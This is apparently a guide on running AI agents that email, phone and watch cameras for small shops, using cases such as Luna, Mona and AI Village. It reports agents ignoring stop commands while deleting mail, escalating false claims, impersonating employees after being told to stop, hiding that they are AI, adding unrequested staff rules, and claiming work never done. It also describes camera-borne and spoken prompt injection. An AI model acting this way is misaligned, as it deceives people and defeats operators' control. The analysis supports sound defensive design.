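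Yue's messages did not stop the agent, according to the screenshot that Willison (2026) describes. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. It had removed hundreds of emails by the time Yue reached the computer and shut the program down.

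The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a record of the incident, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which attributes the loss to an agent that ignored Yue's commands. The agent did ignore her messages telling it to stop. But if Yue's explanation is correct, it did not ignore her original instruction, because the model no longer had it, and a more obedient model would have made the same mistake. Yue was not certain that this was the full explanation. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

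Afterwards the agent apologised, said it had saved her rule in memory, and promised it wouldn't happen again. A rule in memory is more likely to persist than one in a chat message, but it is still only an instruction, and the agent may still fail to follow it.

Yue called it a rookie mistake and said weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it could not have revealed the fault. A better test uses a full-size copy of the real mailbox and runs long enough for compaction to happen several times.

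The operator also needs a way to stop the agent without messaging it. From her phone, Yue could only send the agent more messages, which it wasn't acting on. Most mail providers let the account holder withdraw a program's access from any device, and this works whatever the agent is doing. It helps to practise this before the agent starts work.

### Emails that nobody asked for

The AI Village agents harmed people unconnected with the project. In autumn 2025, its organisers told them to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents began promoting it to charities. Most of the roughly 300 emails they wrote for this and a later goal contained false statements. Because the agents had invented addresses, only a few dozen of the emails reached a person.

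One charity, Heifer International, did reply to two of the agents, declining both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus had a note of the refusal in its memory, next to the claim of validation. Tekofsky found no reasoning in which an agent stated an intention to lie.

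A person reviewing these emails would have needed Heifer's own letter to spot the falsehood, because the agents' notes and messages supported each other. Checking a sample of the early emails might not have been enough. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game to journalists, most of them were accurate at first but became inaccurate after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed truthful, but it wrote only seven emails.

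On Christmas Day 2025 the organisers gave the agents a new goal, to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public record of code changes and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. Pike replied in public that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. According to a summary by AI Village, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, and those who complained included Guido van Rossum, the creator of the language Python.

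Opus recorded the email to Pike as a completed act of kindness, citing as evidence that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. This proved only that the email had been sent. The email was unwelcome even though it carried a clear notice that it came from an AI system.

Willison objected to letting agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. He argued that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. AI Village had treated the agents' false claims as the interesting problem, but Willison thought that missed the point, since everyone knows that agents make mistakes.

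Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents need email accounts because the project studies how well they can do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded he should have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. Gizmodo reported that he still defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. The organisers first responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited email.

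Willison at first thought this a weak remedy, since the organisers could have switched off the accounts, but then realised that an agent with free use of a web browser could register for another account elsewhere. A later case suggests that he was right to worry. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an unsolicited email whose sender described itself as an autonomous Claude agent and said it had set up its own mail server. Schneier accepted that a person might have written it, though he thought it read like AI. Limits on a shop agent's email tool are of little use if the agent also has a browser that can open any webmail site.

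By June 2026, AI Village had gone further and required agents to get staff approval before contacting a new person, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Agents submit the recipient and the text, and the staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. The staff added the rule because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Agents may reply without approval to people who wrote to them first.

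The exemption for replies makes sense for protecting strangers' time, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection, where the attacker writes first. A shop therefore also needs its limits on what the agent can reveal in a reply. The rule also depends partly on the agents' cooperation, since the organisers tell them to ask and, if refused, not to send. A shop can do better by having the harness hold every message to a new address until someone releases it.

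### Mona, the suppliers and the police

Suppliers and the police had to deal with what Mona sent them. When Mona makes a mistake in an order, which happens often, it tends to send the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. It also applied for an outdoor seating permit through the Swedish police's online service, and included a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside the café. The police sent the application back for revision.

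Mona also used an Andon Labs employee's name when it wrote to the alcohol licensing department, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name. The harness could have held any email that had an employee's name as the sender or in the signature.

Willison considered all this worse than the email to Pike. The recipient of a thank-you note can ignore it, but a supplier has to sort out the order and an official has to examine the drawing. He did not think it ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" who had not agreed to take part, and he wanted a person to approve outbound actions that affect others.

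Andon Labs defends the café as a way to find such problems early. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told Daily Sabah that the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. The company also says the café is not a commercial venture, and that nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgment alone because Andon Labs formally employs the staff. That protects the baristas but doesn't address Willison's complaint, which was about the suppliers and the police.

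People also send bad drawings and rushed corrections, which would be a better defence. It partly holds for suppliers, who can charge for late changes or drop a difficult customer, but a permit office can do neither. A person who draws a bad plan also loses an evening over it, so they have a reason to get it right next time, while making another sketch takes an agent almost no time or effort.

Andon Labs could have found this fault without involving the police, because anyone there who looked at the sketch before it went out would have learned that Mona draws streets it has never seen. Sending it added only the officials' reaction, and it took up their time. The case for contact with outsiders is stronger when the operator needs to learn how those outsiders behave, as with the customers of Andon Labs' first vending machine.

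Taken literally, Willison's rule would cover nearly all of a café's mail, because every order affects a supplier. A narrower rule, requiring approval only for new recipients and for anything sent to a public authority, would have covered the sketch and the licensing emails, but not the "EMERGENCY" messages, which went to suppliers Mona already dealt with. A delay would work better for those. Business Today (2026) reported that Mona reviews its tasks and answers email roughly every 30 minutes. If the harness held each order for an hour before sending it, Mona would have at least one more chance to find a mistake and cancel the order.

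## Giving the agent a phone line, and telling people it is an AI

The harness can hold an email for an hour before sending it, but a caller expects an answer within a second or two, so nobody can approve the agent's words before the caller hears them. Because it has to answer quickly, an agent that writes careful emails may also run on a weaker model when it speaks, as Luna did.

### How a voice agent works

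The older design chains three models together. The first voice version of ChatGPT worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

1. A speech-to-text model turns the caller's words into text.
2. A language model reads the text, calls tools if it needs them, and writes a reply.
3. A text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud.

The operator can replace any of the three parts and can easily log the text passed between them. But each step adds delay, and the language model receives only a transcript of the caller's words. If the first model writes "Stein" for "Stine", the language model receives only the wrong spelling.

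A newer design uses one model that both takes in and produces sound. It can respond faster and pick up on tone. Early models of this kind still waited for a silence before answering, so they sometimes interrupted a caller who had only paused to find an order number. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It passes difficult questions to a larger model and keeps the conversation going while it waits. In September, OpenAI opened it to other companies for uses including phone lines. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists a price of $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of the larger model.

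### Why operators choose smaller models for calls

Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that people take turns in conversation within a fraction of a second. An older voice agent has to decide that the caller has finished before its language model can start work. If it decides too early, it cuts the caller off, and if it decides too late, the reply feels slow.

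For *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) made 3,300 simulated calls to eleven voice agents, each playing a card-services clerk at a fictional bank. They set three of the chained agents to wait for about 0.8 seconds of silence before replying. The fastest of the three took a median of 1.95 seconds to answer, which left only roughly one second for transcribing the caller's words, generating a reply and converting it to speech.

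A model that reasons before it speaks can easily take longer than that. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.33 seconds to produce its first sound at high reasoning effort, compared with 1.25 seconds for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. In August 2026, LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, tested models on a hotel receptionist's work. Its *Benchmarks* recommends Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, because it answered fastest and cost little while passing 82% of the tests.

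A smaller model can be less accurate without being faster, though. In the bank test, OpenAI's full-size voice model completed 67% of calls correctly, and the mini version completed 51%. The mini version cost less than half as much per call but was slightly slower (1.79 seconds against 1.53). Operators should time both models on real calls before choosing the smaller one for speed.

Dividing the work, as GPT-Live does, removes much of the reason to use a small model for everything. But the caller may change the request while the larger model is still working on the old one, and the system may then act on the outdated request. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jarvis* with scripted interruptions. With all its checks on, their system made no such errors in 240 runs. When they removed the check that compares a plan with the caller's latest request, it carried out an outdated action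 in 72 of 240 runs. In a shop, that could mean ordering twelve candles for a customer who has just changed the order to six.

### The tea that Luna never ordered

NBC News phoned Luna several days before the shop opened. Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the brand, but the shop didn't sell tea. A few minutes after the call, Luna emailed, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." It added that it had a problem with making up plausible details under conversational pressure.

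A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but the email does suggest that the text model could see some record of what the voice had said. An operator can arrange this deliberately by having the harness give the transcript and the shop's records to the stronger model after each call. The stronger model then looks for false statements and drafts a correction. This helps only if the shop can reach the caller before they act on the mistake.

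Petersson told NBC News that the text system was much more reliable than the voice, so Andon Labs switched to communicating with Luna only in writing. Customers still used the corded phone to check out. When a reporter tried to buy a candle, Luna asked which one, but the candle had no label. A weak voice model's mistakes are easier to catch at checkout, since the customer is holding the goods and can check the amount before paying.

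Callers were still getting false promises some weeks later. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that its voice agent, Wren, had told customers the shop would call them back, although the line could only receive calls. Sherwood's reporter had been waiting for such a call. After he thanked Luna at the end of the interview, the voice continued with what sounded like an internal note: "That went well. Jon asked sharp questions". This note was harmless, but an agent could read out a note about another customer's complaint to a stranger in the same way.

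Luna also told Sherwood that the shop stocked tea and made a good margin on it. The shop may well have added tea since April, but a caller can't tell a true answer from an invented one. The phone model should look up the stock list during the call and, if the lookup fails, say it doesn't know.

### A company staffed by agents with phone numbers

The journalist Evan Ratliff had met the same problem in 2024, when he connected an AI version of himself to a phone number and had it ring call centres. In a recording broadcast by Radiolab (2024), the AI gave its account number as 123456789. When the clerk couldn't find that account, the AI offered 987654321.

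In 2025 Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up where, he told Scientific American, all the other co-founders and employees were AI agents. The agents had names, personas, email addresses, Slack accounts and phone numbers, and their main job was to create an app. They could also start calls. Ratliff's article for Wired, excerpted in Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, opens with his chief technology officer, an agent called Ash Roy, unexpectedly phoning him at lunch. The agents fabricated some of their progress reports, according to Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025).

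Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, who worked under an agent called Megan. R&D World reports that Megan fired Julia by voicemail, then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there. Whatever the cause, the decision Megan delivered by phone did not affect what it did on Slack. An agent that uses several channels needs one shared record of its decisions, which the harness adds to the model's context before each call or message. The phone tool should also be unable to deliver decisions that need a person's approval, such as firing someone.

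### How voice compares with text on the same tasks

The best comparison comes from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test made by the customer-service company Sierra with a Princeton researcher. It turns 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text test into phone calls with a simulated caller. The tasks involve shops, airlines and telecoms companies. A typical one is to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct the customer's address. The agent passes only if the company's database is right at the end.

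In text, GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks. Three voice models solved between 31% and 51% over a clear line, and between 26% and 38% when the calls included background noise, varied accents and interruptions. Voice models have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026, and the results table in Wang and colleagues' paper includes an even higher score.

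| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5 | 85% |
| Text, GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Voice, chained models with GPT-4.1 in the middle | 31% |
| Voice, GPT-Realtime 2 | 42% |
| Voice, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% |
| Voice, GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra behind it | 82% |

The two GPT-4.1 results are the most direct evidence of how much the phone itself lowers performance, because the same language model did much worse when it had to work through a transcript. The last row shows how much of that loss a strong model in the background can recover. But the 85% comes from an older text model, so the 82% doesn't prove that voice agents perform as well as the text agents of late 2026.

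In Ray and colleagues' calls, the agents had the most trouble verifying who the caller was. They got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and could then do nothing else for those callers. Accents made this worse for some models. On the shop tasks, accents cut the score of xAI's model from 48% to 30%, while the score of Google's barely changed. The accents were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to real callers, but an operator should test the line with people who speak the way its customers do.

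Some agents also reported work they hadn't done. One said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 clear mismatches like this among 1,290 failed criteria, across ten of the eleven agents. That is a small share, but a caller has no reason to doubt such a statement. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents recommends checking which tools ran and what changed in the records, as well as what the agent said. A shop can protect customers in the same way by having the harness send a confirmation filled in from the order record. If no confirmation arrives, the customer knows something went wrong.

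### Checking who is calling

A familiar number or voice is weak evidence of who is calling. Callers can fake the number on the display, and Ratliff told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a minute of recorded speech was enough to make a fairly good copy of someone's voice. A thief could therefore call the shop using a copy of a supplier's voice and ask for future payments to go to a new bank account.

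The agents in the bank test were good at refusing crude demands. They correctly handled all 33 calls in which someone invoked the branch manager to try to bypass the checks, and 32 of 33 in which someone spoke a prompt injection aloud. They were much worse at keeping quiet about why they refused. They handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly when the caller tried to find out which answer was wrong, and only 11 when the caller fished for the name or address on file. A thief can use those hints to pass the check on the next call.

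A better instruction may help, but it is safer not to show the model the correct answers. The harness can compare the caller's details with the record and return only "match" or "no match" to the model. The model then can't reveal which detail was wrong, because it doesn't have that information. The caller can type numbers on the keypad, which avoids mishearing.

| What the caller wants | Check before the agent helps |
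|---|---|
| Opening hours or stock | None |
| News of an order | Order number, and a code sent to the email address on the order |
| A new delivery address or a refund | The same code, then the agent reads the change back and waits for a yes |
| New bank details, staff information or a password | None is enough; a person rings back on a number already on file |

Businesses already sell agents that follow the middle rows. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one from Yuma that identifies the caller, finds the order and gets spoken confirmation before it changes an address or issues a refund.

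### Handing over to a person, and emergencies

Contact centres measure "containment", the share of calls that the automated system resolves without a person. As a target, this can reward an agent for holding on to callers it can't help. At 20 calls a day, a failure rate of 18% would mean three or four failed calls. Most calls to a small shop are easier than changing a flight, but some callers will always need somebody else. The harness should transfer the call when:

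- the caller asks for a person;
- the agent has failed twice to identify the caller or understand the request;
- the caller mentions an injury, a threat or a legal claim;
- the request needs approval under the shop's own rules.

The person who picks up should see a short summary and the transcript, so the caller doesn't have to start again. If nobody is free, the tool should create a call-back task with a name and a deadline. The agent should promise a call back only after the tool confirms the task exists, which would have prevented Wren's empty promises.

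Fixed rules also matter when a caller is pushy. In the bank test, agents acting as the clerk had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents followed the procedure in only 1 of 33 calls. A harness that rejects the second step until the first is complete enforces the order even if the model would otherwise skip ahead.

If a caller reports an emergency, such as a fire or an injury, the agent should tell them to hang up and dial 911, or 112 in the European Union, and the harness should alert the staff. The agent should not call emergency services itself, because it could give them invented details. Its call may also go to the wrong place, because internet phone services usually rely on the address the customer registered, which could be the operator's office.

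A frightened customer might try to call an ambulance from a phone on a shop counter, like the one at Andon Market. If the phone connects only to the agent, it needs a label saying so, and the staff need an ordinary phone nearby.

### Whom Luna told

Anyone who deals with an agent, on any channel, has to decide how far to trust it, and the most basic fact they need is that it is an AI. In its video interviews with job applicants, Luna kept its camera off and decided not to say it was an AI unless they asked. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, it replied that the fact "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Saporiti reports in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that some applicants found out only by pressing Luna, for example by asking it to turn on its camera.

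Saporiti reports that Luna didn't tell suppliers it was an AI either. In one email to an art vendor, Luna even said it would be happy to come by the studio. It did tell the local press, who were interested in the shop because an AI was involved. Luna thus disclosed that it was an AI where this brought publicity, but not where it might have hurt the shop.

The mural's painter told NBC News that they did not know at first that they were dealing with an AI. They wrote that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" and was not straightforward until they confronted Luna. They finished the job, but said that part of the pleasure of painting signs for local businesses was getting to know the owners. They asked NBC not to name them because they feared that Luna might retaliate.

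If good applicants would leave on learning that an AI is involved, that fact matters to them, and hiding it takes the decision out of their hands. Luna's reason for not mentioning it has some merit, since a surprising line in a job advertisement could put off people who would have liked the job. An operator can address the worry about confusion by adding a sentence on what the agent does and who the formal employer is.

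The case for disclosure is weaker with a candle wholesaler, who gets the same money whoever places the order. But the shop can disclose in one line of text that an AI wrote the order, and the wholesaler can then watch for typical AI mistakes, such as an offer to visit, and ask for a person before accepting anything unusual.

### What disclosure does to people's behaviour

Luna was right that disclosure can put people off. Luo, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either an AI voice or a human worker. When the AI didn't identify itself, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. When told, customers cut the conversation short and thought the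 same AI less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The drop was smaller when the disclosure came late in the call. It was also smaller among customers who had used AI before, which suggests that the effect may be weaker now that more than a billion people use AI. These were also unexpected sales calls, so people had little reason to stay on the line. A customer who calls a shop to ask about an order wants something and will probably put up with more. In a later field experiment on job interviews, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), 78% of applicants who were given a choice picked the AI interviewer.

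Not telling people that an agent is an AI can also reduce trust if they find out. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025) and found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI for their work, and less still when somebody else exposed it. These experiments concerned people who used AI as a tool, so they are only indirect evidence about agents, but the painter's reaction is consistent with their findings.

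The lost sales in the sales experiment show how many customers would have declined had they known they were talking to an AI. They are not a good reason to delay disclosure until the end of the call, because a business that did so to keep those sales would be relying on customers mistaking the AI for a person.

### What the law requires

The rules differ by place, channel and who the agent is talking to. These matter most to a shop in San Francisco or a café in Stockholm.

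| Rule | Since | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious |
| California's bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019 | Don't use a disguised bot online to deceive people into buying or voting a certain way |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, amended May 2025 | Tell consumers if they clearly ask |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Give clear notice if a consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person |
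| US FCC ruling on AI voices | 8 February 2024 | Get consent before calling consumers with an AI voice |
| California's call-recording law | 1967 | Get everyone's consent before recording a confidential call |

The European rule is the broadest. People must be told clearly that they are dealing with an AI, no later than their first interaction with it. The duty falls on the "provider", which includes a company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name, so an operator who builds an agent on someone else's model should assume it is covered. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Under this rule, an agent such as Mona would have to disclose that it is an AI in an email to a Swedish supplier or in a job interview.

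Another part of Article 50 deals with marking synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. OpenAI has added a watermark of this kind to supported GPT-Live audio. A person on the phone can't hear the watermark, so it doesn't replace a spoken disclosure.

California's bot law covers only online communication, and a violation requires an intent to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about a sale or an election. Luna probably didn't violate it by not saying it was an AI in job interviews. Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers, which leaves out most suppliers and job applicants. Utah also requires licensed professionals, such as doctors, to disclose AI at the start of high-risk conversations, even if nobody asks. An operator with customers in several states will find it simpler to tell all callers they are talking to an AI than to sort them by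 state.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone calls, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on robocalls. The month before, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for faking the caller ID.

The ruling affects calls the agent makes, not calls it answers. A customer who gives the shop a number for an order has generally agreed to a call about that order, but FCC rules require written consent for marketing calls. The law also covers calls to mobile phones that people use for business, as many small suppliers do. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

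The ruling doesn't require the voice to say that it is an AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024, and operators should check its status before calling consumers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law. A court could therefore decide that the law doesn't cover AI voices, but an operator would be unwise to count on that, because the law's term "artificial voice" describes them well.

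A voice agent usually produces a transcript even if nobody meant to record the call, so recording needs separate attention. US federal law allows recording if one party consents, and the shop can be that party. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, and a caller can sue for $5,000 per violation. The company that supplies the voice software can add to the risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a case proceed against Google over AI software that monitored other companies' customer calls, partly because Google could have used the calls for its own purposes. An operator should therefore find out what its supplier may do with the audio. In the EU, a recorded voice is personal data, so the shop needs a legal ground for keeping it and has to tell the caller why it is kept.

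### Wording for calls and emails

The harness should play the opening words as a fixed message, so that the model can't skip or rephrase them. For a call that the agent answers, it could be:

> "Hello, you've reached Andon Market. I'm Luna, an AI system. We record and transcribe calls to handle your request and check my work. If you don't want that, please hang up and email us instead. To speak to a person, say 'person' at any time."

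Recording should start only after this message. For a call that the agent makes, the caller's consent to the recording is less clear, so the message should ask for it:

> "Hello, I'm Luna, an AI system calling for Andon Market about your order. May I record this call? If not, I can ask a person to ring you."

If the answer is no, the harness has to stop the transcript as well as the audio. A shop that has nobody to return the call should offer an email instead.

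An email signature can be more specific, because the harness knows whether anyone approved the message:

> Luna, AI agent for Andon Market
> An AI system wrote and sent this email without a person checking it. To reach a person, write to [name and address] or call [number].

If somebody approved the email, the second line can read "An AI system wrote this email and [name] approved it." A first email to a job applicant or a craftsperson should also mention the AI in its opening sentence, since people often decide whether to reply before they reach the signature.

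## Letting the agent see through security cameras

An agent can tell a caller in its first sentence that it is an AI, but people in front of a camera get no such message, and employees may be in view for their whole shift. But a camera is one of the few ways an agent can check what employees and suppliers tell it, so the operator has to decide which images the agent gets and what it may do with them.

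### What the agent receives

An agent with a camera sees separate still images rather than watching continuously. The harness takes an image at fixed intervals or when the agent calls a camera tool, and puts it in the context window. The model converts the image into numbers that it can process together with text, and writes a description such as "candle shelf half empty, one person at the counter". Images take up a lot of space in the context window, so the harness may soon remove the image and keep only the description. A mistake in the description can then affect decisions for weeks, and nobody can check it unless the harness has also saved the image.

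The agent sees nothing between images. If the harness takes one every ten minutes, or 60 over a shop's ten-hour day, a 30-second theft has a 5% chance of appearing in one of them. Two images a day are enough to spot a half-empty shelf, because it stays that way until somebody fills it. According to the trade news site blooloop, Andon Labs listed preventing theft among the physical work that Luna needed people to do.

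### Luna and the employee's phone

During a slow hour at Andon Market, the cameras showed Luna an employee using a phone. Luna then updated the employee handbook with stricter rules on phone use during shifts, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Moneywise quotes Lukas Petersson's reaction: "We saw that and thought, wow, it feels dystopian."

Many shops restrict phones, and a human manager might have done the same, but one on the shop floor would have known whether any work was waiting and could have asked what the employee was doing. Luna also gives its employees tasks on Slack, which people often read on their phones, so an image like this could show someone reading Luna's instructions. The press didn't report what the employee was doing.

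Luna had also forgotten a policy it wrote by the time it moved to dismiss a worker for lateness in August, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs could have prevented the phone rule by requiring approval for every change to the handbook, or by not giving Luna images of the employees.

### Bengt's face recogniser

Bengt, the agent in Andon Labs' own office, had a camera facing the desks. The staff told it to train a model to recognize their faces. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Bengt became "super excited" and checked the camera every half hour to identify as many people as it could. It needed better pictures, so it offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera.

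The operator chose the goal, and Bengt chose only how to reach it. Backlund was free to refuse Bengt's offer, and could do so easily as a founder of the company. A shop clerk might not feel free to refuse the same offer from an agent that sets their shifts. A rule in the harness that blocks gifts to employees without approval would have helped. A spending cap would not have helped much, because the purchases could be small.

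Bengt also used its camera on someone outside the company. It hired a worker to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions and watched his progress without telling him about the camera or that it was an AI. Andon Labs admits both omissions in *Towards a happy future with AI employers* and says it will make sure Bengt discloses both facts next time. When the company called the worker afterwards, he had no complaints and said he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because it sounded like a bot on the phone. He probably couldn't have told from the way it sounded that he was being watched through a camera.

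Commercial camera makers promise more restraint with face data. Ring (2025), Amazon's home-camera company, said in written answers that users of its "Familiar Faces" feature can delete any profile along with its biometric data, and that Ring doesn't use this data to train models. If an operator lets an agent build its own face recogniser, the operator has to make and keep such promises.

### How often models misread images

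In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures, so a model may miscount candles on a crowded shelf.

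Most strong models get a single question right nearly every time. To test consistency, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would answer every variant correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Visual sets with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 77% |
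| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% |

These figures make the models seem worse than they would be in a shop. The researchers kept only questions that had already caused some model to fail, and even a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The differences between models matter more to an operator, because a shop that takes an image every few minutes has a reason to choose a cheap model, and the cheap models did far worse.

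More reasoning does little to make a model consistent on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found that current models are consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, and in 41% it drew a wrong conclusion about something the image only implied, such as a hidden quantity or a person's intent. An image of an employee with a phone can only imply that they are neglecting their work, so a model could describe the image perfectly and still misjudge the employee.

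Agents also have difficulty combining several images into one layout. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can draw an apartment's floor plan from photographs. In spring 2026 the founders told Latent Space that no model did significantly better than chance, though newer models have since done better. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent works through 50 apartments with about 20 photographs each. People find the task hard too, scoring about 0.59 on a subset of the apartments, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect plan. A shop can avoid the problem by giving the agent a labelled floor plan that shows where each camera points.

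### Why most alarms can be false

A model that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the harness checks 60 images a day for breaches of a phone rule, 2% of the images show a breach, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not an image shows one.

- The day has 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 breaches, and the model flags 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 of them.
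- The other 58.8 images show no breach, but the model flags 58.8 × 0.05 = 2.94 of them anyway.

That makes about 4.1 alarms a day, of which 28% (1.14 ÷ 4.08) are correct. Over 30 days, the model would flag employees correctly 34 times and wrongly 88 times.

| Accuracy both ways | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.9 | 16% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 28% |
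| 99% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% |

One way to reduce false alarms is to ask the model twice and act only if it raises the alarm both times, but this works less well if the model repeats its errors. Kelly and colleagues found that only about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The rest came from questions it got wrong on every attempt. If half of the false alarms recur like this, about 1.5 a day pass the second check, and only around 42% of the remaining alarms are right, compared with 88% if the errors were independent.

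A second model is of limited help because different models tend to fail on the same images. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* similarly found that when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

Having a person look at the image is a better check, and four images a day take only a few minutes. How much a false alarm matters depends on what it leads to. One about an empty shelf sends an employee on a short walk, but one about the employee could lead to a warning they didn't deserve.

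### Text in view of the camera

Prompt injection can also come through the camera, since anyone who enters a shop can hold up a sign, and posters, parcels and T-shirts carry text too. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that written signs could redirect drones and driverless vehicles whose AI models interpret camera images. The tests were mostly in simulation, but the attack also worked on a small real vehicle.

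A sign in a shop could make the agent report a full shelf as empty, or buy something if the same agent holds the payment card. A good defence is to have a separate model look at the image and return only answers from a fixed list, such as "full", "low", "empty" or "can't tell". A sign could still cause a wrong answer, but an order to spend money couldn't reach the agent through that list.

The same arrangement would have prevented Luna's phone rule, since "employee on phone" would not be on the list. It also enforces the limit on what the camera may be used for.

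### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an image of an identifiable person is personal data. The operator needs a legal ground for taking it, has to tell people about the camera, and can keep the image only as long as the purpose requires. Consent is usually a weak ground for monitoring employees, because they can't easily refuse their employer. Most shops rely instead on a "legitimate interest", such as preventing theft, which they have to weigh against employees' privacy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says storage beyond 72 hours needs stronger justification.

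The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This is a written analysis of why the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and which safeguards apply. In their guidance, regulators list nine signs of high risk and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Using an AI agent to monitor employees involves at least three: systematic monitoring, people in a weak position and new technology.

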